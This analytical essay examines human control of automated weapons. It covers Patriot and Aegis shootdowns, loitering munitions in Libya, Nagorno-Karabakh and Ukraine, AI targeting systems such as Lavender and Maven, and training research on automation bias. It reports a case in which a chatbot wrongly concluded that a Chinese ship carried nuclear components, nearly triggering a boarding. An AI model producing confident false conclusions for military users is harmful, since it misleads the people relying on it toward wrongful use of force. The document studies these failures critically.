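The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error, but it is harder to show that they relied on the software more than they had reason to. They made the one check available at the console, and its result agreed with the symbol. Their training had covered generic threats, not the specific threat from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. They therefore misjudged how accurate the software was, and mostly acted sensibly given that belief. They could still have waited a little, but the Army had taught them to fire early.

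Automation bias explains the F/A-18 case even less well. Commanders had put the launchers on standby because they no longer fully trusted the software, and the tactical director was trying to prepare for a decision. The director lost track of the system's mode, which is a failure of situational awareness. Trust in the machine may have mattered more just after launch, when nobody aborted the engagement.

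Central Command's investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures in the F/A-18 case, according to the news story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. This casts some doubt on the claim that the crews simply followed their training, but the published summary gave no details, so the violation could have been anything from a skipped safeguard to a technicality. On the public evidence, the organisation seems to bear most of the responsibility for the Tornado shootdown. For the F/A-18, it is hard to tell how much was due to a badly designed procedure and how much to one person's mistake in using it.

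### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis is a ship-based air defence system that, like the Patriot, can identify targets and fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the services organised their people very differently around similar machines.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Sailors help to identify tracks even when the software could do it |
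| People involved | Two in the control van, under a battalion command post | 17 air-defence positions on the Vincennes |
| Message of training | React quickly and trust the system | Equipment may fail, and the sailor is responsible |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on the system and the Navy more on the person, and that neither approach removed the risk. The contrast is useful, but they support it with a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. Under the manual, sailors are also to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, which is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

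A few accidents cannot show which organisation is safer, particularly as the two systems faced different threats. The Navy's approach also failed in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 after mistaking it for a Houthi anti-ship missile, as described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

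On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The Airbus carried 290 people and left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the events minute by minute:

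- 06:47 GMT: the ship's radar detects the airliner 47 nautical miles away. An operator enters it as unknown and assumed to be an enemy.
- 06:50: another operator sees an IFF code that the crew associates with Iranian F-14 fighters and announces a possible F-14. Someone adds that label to the large display screens.
- 06:51: the ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge this.
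- 06:52: the aircraft passes 20 miles without answering radio warnings. Rogers holds fire.
- 06:53: Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending towards the ship and decides to fire.
- 06:54: two missiles hit the airliner eight miles away. Everyone on board dies.

The airliner was climbing the whole time. The tapes and the crew's memories disagree on almost everything that made it look like an attacker.

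| | Ship's recorded data | A crew member's recollection |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| Altitude at 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Altitude at launch, 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Speed in the last minute | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

### What Aegis displayed

Aegis supplied the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and IFF code, and the crew had to work out what these meant. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The code did not prove the flight was civilian, because military aircraft also used Mode III. The only type shown on the large screens was "F-14", which the crew had entered. Kahn and colleagues simplify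 the official findings when they write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this.

Those screens could not show live altitude either, so officers had to read it from a smaller display at a console. Rogers did not normally use his and relied on officers better trained to read it. His chief air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it before passing on a colleague's report that the aircraft was descending. The adviser later explained, "I reacted to people". His error was closer to automation bias, with a trusted colleague in place of the machine. It was not algorithm aversion, because he had not rejected the machine's data.

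The equipment also contributed to the false F-14 identification. The operator had set the IFF unit to receive signals from the distance of the airfield, and this setting did not change as the airliner flew away, so the unit probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the flight schedule but missed Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was late.

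It is less certain why an operator reported that the airliner was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack perceive what fits that expectation and discard what does not. Another possible explanation is that track numbers were confused. The ship first labelled the airliner 4474, but the linked computers soon changed this to 4131 and gave the old number to a different aircraft. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Rogers asked about 4474 and was correctly told that it was descending, but the number now belonged to a US Navy jet.

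The official timeline, parts of which the Pentagon deleted before publication, supports some of this. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that a crew member remembered for the airliner. But its altitude was 11,900 feet, well above 7,800, and the published timeline does not include Rogers's question or the answer. The mix-up may explain the speed better than it explains the descent.

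### What an inquiry can establish

Recorded data can settle what happened. Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the tapes showed it climbing inside the corridor. Without the tapes, the crew's sincere but mistaken memories might have remained the official account.

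It is harder to establish whether Rogers would still have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Fogarty thought he might not have. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal, and censured the air-defence adviser for not checking it. Crowe thought altitude was unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, and had the censure withdrawn. All three had the same evidence and belonged to the military whose conduct was in question.

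The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and was emitting no fighter radar signals. A correct judgement was therefore possible, but the comparison is limited because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes.

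Inquiries also begin with a disaster, which makes some evidence look more important than it did at the time. In 1988 the climbing altitude was one reading among many in a noisy room, though it stands out now. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because the evidence the board found sufficient had looked different during the engagement. It is fairer to ask whether the same evidence would have justified holding fire on every similar occasion, including when the threat was real. Nobody held an inquiry into the nine successful Patriot engagements, so there is no public record of whether those crews checked any more carefully.

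Remedies for one accident can contribute to the next. The standby practice adopted after the Tornado's loss made possible the order that destroyed the F/A-18. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf in May 1987, American commanders there received revised rules stressing that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. Rogers was following those rules when he fired on Flight 655 just over a year later.

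## Human control of loitering munitions and AI targeting since 2020

The inquiries into the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns had recordings, timelines and crew testimony, but little comparable evidence has become public from the wars since 2020. For loitering munitions, outsiders mostly have manufacturers' claims, wreckage and strike videos that armies chose to release. Bode and Watts say that such gaps fundamentally limit what anyone can know about the quality of human control. Much of the detail about AI systems that recommend targets to headquarters staffs comes from anonymous officials. Public debate often fails to distinguish between what a weapon can do, what its manufacturer says the operator does and what someone has observed.

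### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's Turkish-backed government pursued retreating fighters allied with General Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the fighters. The panel said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

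The panel's wording does not establish that a loitering munition attacked soldiers autonomously, although news reports presented this as the first such attack. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone hit the convoys. "Programmed to" describes what the weapon could do, and a munition that can attack without a link can presumably also attack with one. The passage is one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and it does not explain how the panel knew which mode the crews had chosen.

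STM, the Turkish maker, replied that the operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions, in line with the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". In an essay for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts point out that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". The two statements are compatible if crews used only the manual mode. But STM's denial has the same weakness as the panel's claim, because the company doesn't necessarily know how soldiers in Libya used the weapon.

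The government's forces used the Kargu-2 in combat, including against a Russian-made Pantsir air-defence vehicle. It is not known whether one ever attacked without a person's approval, and finding out would require the munition's log or an account from a member of its crew.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used Harops and other Israeli loitering munitions in its 2020 war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. According to the Harop's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), the operator selects the target and can still abort the attack during the dive. The public has mostly seen footage from Azerbaijan's defence ministry of munitions and armed drones hitting radars, launchers and vehicles.

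The videos show that the weapons worked and that the picture was often good enough for a person to recognise the target, but they show very little about how well the operators judged. A clip that ends on impact does not show how long the operator had been watching or whether the software had suggested the target. The ministry also had a strong incentive to publish its successes. If operators had approved ten doubtful targets and hit eight launchers and two lorries, the ministry would probably have published only the strikes on the launchers.

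Many of these targets were also fairly easy to judge. A large radar on a hilltop is hard to mistake for anything else, including a civilian vehicle. Good results against air defences are therefore weak evidence of how operators would cope with a lorry on a busy road.

### Lock-on and jamming in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both used loitering munitions, including Russia's Lancet-3 and the American Switchblades supplied to Ukraine. They also use very large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by video. Most FPV drones do not wait over an area and search, so they are not strictly loitering munitions, but their pilots have the same problem when the link fails.

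The operator's link to the drone often fails close to the target, where jammers are near and the drone is flying so low that the ground blocks its signal. One solution is lock-on software. Once the operator has marked a target, a simple version stores that patch of the image, searches each new frame for the closest match and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps steering towards the match without the operator.

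By 2025, both sides were fitting small drones with software of this kind. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that year that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached and hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. This explains why armies want the technology. But a drone that hits a lorry chosen by mistake also counts as a success in these figures.

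Without the link, however, the operator cannot abort. If it fails when a drone is 500 metres from a lorry and closing at 100 km/h, the drone takes another 18 seconds to arrive, long enough for a bus travelling at 50 km/h to cover 250 metres. During that time no human is in or on the loop, although one approved the attack. The tracker can also drift. If the lorry passes behind some trees just as a similar vehicle comes out, the tracker's closest match may be a vehicle that the operator never approved.

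Neither problem is automation bias, because the operator accepted no advice from the machine. But under heavy jamming, marking the target may be the operator's final decision. An operator who marks a doubtful vehicle, expecting to check it again later, may have no link by then.

It is hard to tell from footage how much the software does. The picture often breaks up before impact, and a viewer usually cannot see whether the pilot or the tracker was steering in the last seconds. In many published Lancet strikes, a separate reconnaissance drone films the attack, which suggests that people had found the target on that drone's video before the Lancet arrived. If so, any recognition software on the munition may have mattered little.

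In the most serious official finding about drone operators in Ukraine, the UN's commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with small drones around Kherson. The operators could see whom they were attacking through the drones' live cameras, but a clear view helps protect civilians only if the operator intends to spare them.

### Bode and Watts's case that approval is nominal

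Bode and Watts argue that automated targeting may make human control over particular attacks "more nominal than meaningful". The operator would still approve the strike but contribute little judgement to it.

In their essay, Bode and Watts argue that because the weapon's exact target is still undecided at launch, the operator has to make more of the judgement later, when the system proposes a target. They write that operators under stress in rapidly changing combat may then trust the system's output uncritically. In other cases, operators may know too little about the surroundings to doubt it.

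The munitions in the catalogue that are designed to attack people can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. Makers advertise 18 of the catalogue's 24 munitions for use in populated areas. If an operator spends five minutes of a 15-minute flight reaching the area, ten remain to find a target, check it and attack. A range of 5 km also puts the crew within reach of enemy mortars and drones, which gives them good reason to finish quickly and move.

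A reader commenting on the essay described another pressure on operators. Many loitering munitions cannot land again, so one that finds no target is wasted, and operators may attack a doubtful target rather than explain the loss. The commenter offered no evidence, but the incentive is plausible.

Bode and Watts's argument is an inference from how the weapons work, from research on automation bias and from their earlier study of air-defence systems. They write only that operators "may" trust the machine too much, and they cite no inquiry that traced a loitering munition's wrong target to the operator's decision. Such an inquiry would need both the recorded video and the operator's account.

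The inference is reasonable, given what happened to Patriot crews with similarly little time. Its weakest premise is that the munition suggests the target to the operator. Only about a third of the munitions in the catalogue are claimed to have automatic target recognition. An operator who finds the lorry on the video without help may still be hurried, frightened or mistaken, but has no machine-generated label to trust too much. The argument that human control is only nominal is therefore strongest when a munition suggests targets to its operator, is flying over a populated area and has little flight time left.

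### What the operator would fire instead

The best argument on the other side compares these munitions with the alternatives. A howitzer crew depends on coordinates that someone else supplied, and its shell takes about a minute to reach a target 20 km away. Most of the catalogued munitions reportedly let the operator abort, so even a hurried look by a biased operator provides a check that is absent once a shell has been fired.

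Suppose that a headquarters passes on 100 targets and ten are wrong. With shells, all ten wrong attacks go ahead. If operators of loitering munitions notice only a third of the errors, about seven go ahead. The operators' approval is nominal for two-thirds of the wrong targets, but they still prevent about three wrong attacks.

This advantage would disappear, however, if commanders ordered 50% more attacks because the munitions were available and seemed precise. The number of wrong attacks would then return to ten. The advantage over artillery has also narrowed because many artillery crews now have a drone watching the target before they fire, although they still cannot recall a shell after firing it.

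Calling human control "nominal" therefore requires a standard of comparison. An operator's approval can be a much weaker check than "human in the loop" implies and still be better than what the army would otherwise have done. That does not help much if the operator misses too many errors, or if the army would otherwise not have attacked.

### Lavender in Gaza

Other AI systems search through intelligence and recommend targets to a staff before anyone launches a weapon. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that this is a new kind of problem, because a system that nominates targets changes how people decide, whereas a fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision a person has already made. A loitering munition is somewhere between the two.

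The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify people as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites an April 2024 report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The report relied on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

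The Israeli military disputed this account. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither that rule nor one officer's habit shows how long these examinations typically took across the army. Time-stamped records of each review would provide that information.

What the reviewers checked may matter more than how long they took. If one in ten of the people Lavender marked was not a fighter, 1,000 approvals would include about 100 mistakes. According to *+972*, Lavender's mistakes included people who had the same name as a fighter or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Most people who share a man's name are also men, so checking the target's sex would miss nearly all of the same-name mistakes, however long the check took.

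Both sides agree that the system organised intelligence about suspected fighters, but they disagree about whether its output served in practice as a list of approved targets. It is also unknown how many people the army attacked by mistake because of the system, since a mistaken entry leads to an attack only if nobody catches the error and someone orders the strike.

### Maven and the Minab school

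The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, command software made by Palantir. According to Summers, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude model and helped generate and prioritise targets. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Maven enabled strikes on 1,000 targets on the first day.

Striking 1,000 targets on the first day works out to one every 86 seconds. Staffs may have spent longer than that reviewing each target, since they may have prepared many of them long before the war and several teams can work at once. Even a 1% error rate in the target files would have meant ten wrong strikes that day.

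One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported more than 150 dead, about 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Other counts are higher, such as the 168 from Iranian state media cited in The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

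There are two accounts of how the school became a target. The Jerusalem Post relayed a *New York Times* report that, according to preliminary American findings, US Central Command had used outdated information to create the coordinates. In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported that American forces had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both could be true if an old record led the staff to take the school for a military building and they also wrongly believed that a commander was inside.

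The mission found that the Americans had acted recklessly and that the strike was a war crime. It treated the school as the intended aim point, not as a building hit by a missile meant for the nearby military site. The evidence on the cause is less direct. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as saying that civil society organisations considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued more convincingly for its legal conclusion. By mid-September, the Pentagon had not released its own investigation.

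None of this establishes what Maven did. Keating writes that its role remains an open question, though he also says the strike was likely due to outdated data in the system. Maven might have picked out the building from an old record, ranked a target people had entered years earlier, or merely passed the coordinates to the ship that fired. Automation bias would be a good explanation in the first case, a possible one in the second, and almost irrelevant in the third.

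Keating also reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The upgrade suggests that someone was worried about old data, but it does not show that old data caused the accident.

The upgrade will help only if the software can compare the record with a newer, separate source, such as a recent photograph of the building. A person who looks up the building in the same database finds the same old entry, which seems to confirm the recommendation, much as the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the Patriot's label for the Tornado.

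Congress held a hearing on the subject on 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its findings. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to establish who had checked the Minab target.

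### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

Two days after the hearing, CNN reported a case in which AI's part is much clearer. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises it:

1. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
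3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The published accounts leave out what made the officials look again.

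Keating considers this a textbook example of automation bias. It probably was, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer. An analyst who checked it carefully and was still fooled would have made a different kind of mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers were failing to pass on their uncertainty long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

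The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer on a screen invites some doubt, but the same claim in the usual report format looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. Officers who read the report may not have known that a machine had produced its main finding. If so, they were trusting a colleague rather than over-relying on AI. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes likewise trusted a colleague when he passed on the report that the airliner was descending.

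Human review eventually caught the error, which supports having several people between an AI's answer and the use of force. But it caught it late, and CNN found no single standard across the US military and intelligence agencies for verifying what AI produces. One caught error also does not show how many others reviewers missed.

### Reviewing a list and watching a munition

A staff officer reviewing a list of recommended targets and an operator controlling one loitering munition can both approve a machine's mistake, but they work with different evidence.

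| | Operator with one munition | Staff with a target list |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Live video | Files compiled from earlier intelligence |
| Time for each target | Seconds or minutes | Anything from seconds to weeks |
| Errors that are hard to see | A bus outside the picture | A building that has become a school |
| Last chance to stop | The abort command, if the link works | Any later review before launch |
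| Effect of a software fault | Usually one attack at a time | Possibly hundreds of wrong entries at once |

The staff's main advantage is that several people can check each target. If three reviewers work independently and each catches half the errors, only one error in eight gets past them. But if all three read the same file and miss the same errors, half the errors get through, and the three signatures make the target look better supported than it is.

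*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a targeting error made without any AI. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, was in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines decide whom to kill, but thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome. Military staff could likewise use AI to look for reasons a recommended target might be wrong.

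In British targeting, according to Summers, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser assesses whether it should go ahead. Both can do their jobs well and still assume that the target file identifies a building correctly. At Minab, someone also needed to check when anyone had last looked at the building.

A single attack can involve both jobs, when a staff picks a building from a list and sends a loitering munition against it. The operator might see children in the yard and abort, which would correct the staff's mistake. But if headquarters has said the building is a command post, the operator may take the figures in the yard for soldiers, especially if the picture is poor and the battery is running down.

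## How operators are trained

According to Bode and Watts, people have real control over an attack by a loitering munition only if they understand how the targeting system works and fails, understand the situation around the target, and can question a prompt. An operator watching a lorry labelled "rocket launcher" would need to know that the software confuses drainage pipes with launch tubes, notice a bus behind the lorry, and be able to reject the label even when the battery is running down and a commander is waiting for a result.

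Most public research on this training either concerns the Patriot air-defence system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, or comes from laboratory experiments with students. Both are useful for training operators of loitering munitions, although Patriot crews have a more complicated job and the experiments involve no weapons.

### How a course is built

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, a guide for Patriot commanders, define training as job-relevant practice with feedback. A simulator does not count as training on this definition. Hours spent on one teach little unless somebody has worked out what trainees need to practise and tells them how they did. The guide gives the steps for designing a course, which might look like this for a loitering munition:

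1. Specify the job. "Operates the munition" is too vague. "Decides whether a flagged vehicle is a lawful target, and aborts if that changes during the dive" is something an instructor can observe.
2. Break the job into parts, including the mental ones, until they are things the trainee can already do. Judging a flagged vehicle includes comparing its shape with the label, looking for people nearby and working out who could arrive before impact.
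3. Write scenarios that call for each judgement. If trainees are to learn to abort for a bus, some scenarios must contain a bus.
4. Have trainees practise the parts separately, then together.
5. Give feedback until they reach the required standard, both on each part and on the whole job.

Mental tasks are the easiest to leave out of a training task list. A list copied from the equipment manual will include pressing the abort button, but probably not noticing a reason to abort.

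Feedback has to explain why a decision was right or wrong. A trainee might approve a strike on a real launcher after only glancing at the AI's label. An instructor who scores only results would reward that habit, which could later kill the driver of a lorry mislabelled as a launcher. A recording of the trainee's screen would let the instructor ask what the trainee had looked at before approving the strike.

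Scenarios also become less useful with repetition. Hawley and Mares estimate that after about three uses with the same group, trainees recognise a scenario and adjust their responses to it. A unit that runs one session a week would therefore need about 17 new scenarios a year.

Trainees get little practice at catching errors when the software rarely makes them. If 2% of its labels are wrong, a trainee who sees 100 labels will see two errors on average, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. Instructors therefore have to plant errors. But a trainee who sees one wrong label in every four may expect the same rate in combat and reject good advice. Telling trainees the real error rate and ending the course with long sessions at that rate would reduce this risk.

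A simulator is the only safe place to practise some of the hardest decisions, such as what to do when children walk into a yard during the dive. Live flights add wind, poor video and the worry of wasting an expensive munition. Besides realism, the amount of automation during practice can affect what people learn. In *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, Blitch (2012) taught 20 students basic manoeuvres on a simulator for the Predator, a large American drone. All of them flew by hand in the first and last of three practice blocks, but half had an autopilot's help with some manoeuvres in the middle block. The students who had used the autopilot then did worse than the others at landing, which neither group had practised.

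Blitch's sample was small, and landing a drone is a different skill from judging a target. Still, the result is a reason to have trainees identify vehicles on plain video before they see any labels. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) leave open whether people must first learn such a job with less automation. They note that software that filters information can stop beginners from ever learning which details matter.

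Training also has to continue after the course. One Patriot battalion called its air-battle skills "highly perishable", and Hawley and Mares recommend reviewing the basics if more than about a month passes between a soldier's initial course and crew training. For a loitering-munition operator, a software update could be as good a reason for a refresher as the passage of time, since the system may now make different errors from those the operator learned to expect.

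### Drill and judgement

In a drill, a crew repeats a fixed sequence until it becomes automatic. This is a good way to learn to launch a munition, because infantry under fire should not have to think about which cable to connect first. The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticized Patriot training for also using drills to teach decisions that needed judgement.

Hawley and Mares explain the difference with the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of how experts decide under time pressure. Experts usually recognise a pattern they have seen before, recall what worked and quickly imagine how it would turn out this time, rather than listing their options and weighing each one. An operator who has seen 200 correct launcher labels and no wrong ones has learned only one pattern, in which the label means a launcher. An operator who has also seen pipes, cranes and decoys has other patterns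 to compare with the video. So more practice improves judgement only if it is varied.

Hawley and Mares divide training into two stages. Crews first practise ordinary cases in which things are what they seem, until they handle them reliably. They then face confusing scenarios in which the software may be wrong and the usual response may fail. Soldiers told the researchers that the entry-level Patriot certificate, which covered only ordinary cases, was a "learners permit".

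Training needs more than a few planted surprises, because trainees may assume those are the only ones they will face. If every civilian vehicle in the simulator is a bus, operators will learn to look for buses and may miss an ambulance. Hawley and Mares want crews to treat each surprise as one example of a larger class of problems, and to learn to recognise when a situation is no longer routine.

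The main objection to training for judgement is that it takes time, experienced instructors and a steady supply of new scenarios. An army that is losing operators every week may reasonably prefer many people who can follow a drill to a few experts. Hawley and colleagues pass on a warning that most crews could become adaptive but most will not, largely because it takes long hours of practice.

Drill is also useful for checking targets. Looking at the date of the last image of a building is a fixed step that anyone can learn, and it might catch an outdated record that an expert in a hurry would trust. But operators cannot learn from drill how to interpret a recent image that is ambiguous.

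### What the Army changed after 2003

In October 2004 the Army Research Laboratory recommended that, to prevent more Patriot shootdowns, the Army redefine the operators' role so that they really supervised the machine, and reconsider how much expertise the job required. The laboratory's team then compared how long different organisations took to prepare people for similar work.

| Job | Time until fully qualified |
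|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

For enlisted American operators, the gap was larger than the table shows, because more than half of their 19-week course covered maintenance. Israeli trainees alternated between courses and service in a unit. Israeli operators who failed a periodic practical exam automatically came off alert duty.

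Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israelis had found the right length for training, and they give no error rates for Israeli crews. They also rely on an estimate by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman that entry-level expertise in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. That is a rule of thumb, and the same number seems unlikely to apply to every job. The comparison makes eight months look short, but it does not show how many shootdowns a longer course would prevent.

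The Army's first big opportunity to apply the recommendations was Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software upgrade meant to correct faults that had appeared in 2003. The Army also used the upgrade's operational test to try out a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, similar to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser. If it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's control van.

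The test unit prepared from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. It completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley gives several reasons:

- The trainers paid attention to whether events took place, not to what the soldiers could do afterwards.
- The unit did not concentrate on air-battle operations, which were the main subject of the test.
- The standards, teaching methods and feedback were inadequate.

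During the test, the crews again attacked friendly aircraft. The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more operator training than the current standard provided. But according to Hawley, the request to release the software left the training problems mostly unaddressed.

The test unit never received the kind of training that the laboratory had recommended, so this was not a fair trial of the laboratory's ideas. The errors could also have come from faults in the system, which lost tracks and network connections. The case does show that an organisation can complete a training programme on paper without producing competent crews. Developers had also dismissed earlier Patriot problems as training issues that could be fixed later, but Hawley writes that most were never fixed.

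By 2007 the Army had begun to revise training in its air-defence school and units, using more deliberate practice and relying less on crew drills. Hawley called a demonstration of the new methods "a tentative first step". The Army had therefore accepted much of the diagnosis, but it was too early to know whether the new training would work.

Hawley and Mares considered one battalion's existing programme a good basis for reform. New soldiers had 90 days to pass the basic skills, 180 to qualify as part of a crew and 270 to finish the advanced level, with a more intense simulated air battle at each stage. The guide praises this progression but objects to treating training as finished after 270 days. A unit may need to certify soldiers by a deadline to report itself ready, but certification doesn't prove that they can handle an ambiguous target.

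The guide also recommends teaching crews to work together, as airlines do. Members learn to divide tasks, speak up and notice when a colleague is overloaded. In Army aviation, this training produced results about as good as keeping the same people together in a crew. This would help loitering-munition teams in a long war, when casualties and transfers break up crews.

### Seven proposals for teaching supervision

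More than a decade later, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. Each soldier ranked eight problems by how badly they could harm a mission, with eight as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, at 6.9, while automation bias had the second lowest, at 3.0.

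Most of the soldiers said their training had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the machine. This is an encouraging sign that the message got through, but weak evidence of how they would behave, because people who rely too much on a machine may not notice it. Some of the most experienced soldiers were more worried, and said operators could still rely too much on the system for things other than deciding whether to fire.

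Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training:

1. Measure supervisory skills in a standard way, as well as results such as whether the crew destroyed the missile.
2. Teach operators why the system does something, including its limitations, and not just which buttons to press.
3. Help them form an early mental model of how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together.
4. Have teams discuss scenarios away from the console, so they can think through the indirect effects of their actions.
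5. Teach crew coordination directly, so that crews need not discover it by trial and error.
6. Teach which data and messages contribute to situational awareness, and where they come from.
7. Train crew members in one another's roles before deployment.

Teaching operators why the system behaves as it does seems the most useful of these for loitering munitions. Operators who know only that lock-on "follows the target" may trust it when the target passes behind a row of trees, but those who know how the tracker works will realise that it might switch to a similar lorry. Knowing how the tracker works also helps operators in situations that the training scenarios left out.

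The proposals came from interviews and earlier research, and Drzymala and colleagues did not test them on crews. The proposals also don't solve the problem of staying alert. Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time when deployed but rarely monitor for long periods at home, so they have little chance to practise vigilance before deployment.

### Practising with a machine that fails

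The best evidence on whether training can reduce automation bias comes from a series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid warned them of faults and gave a diagnosis, which they could check against the system's own data.

In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey told all 24 participants that an automated diagnostic aid could fail, but only half of them encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those who did checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. Even so, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis when one appeared in the test.

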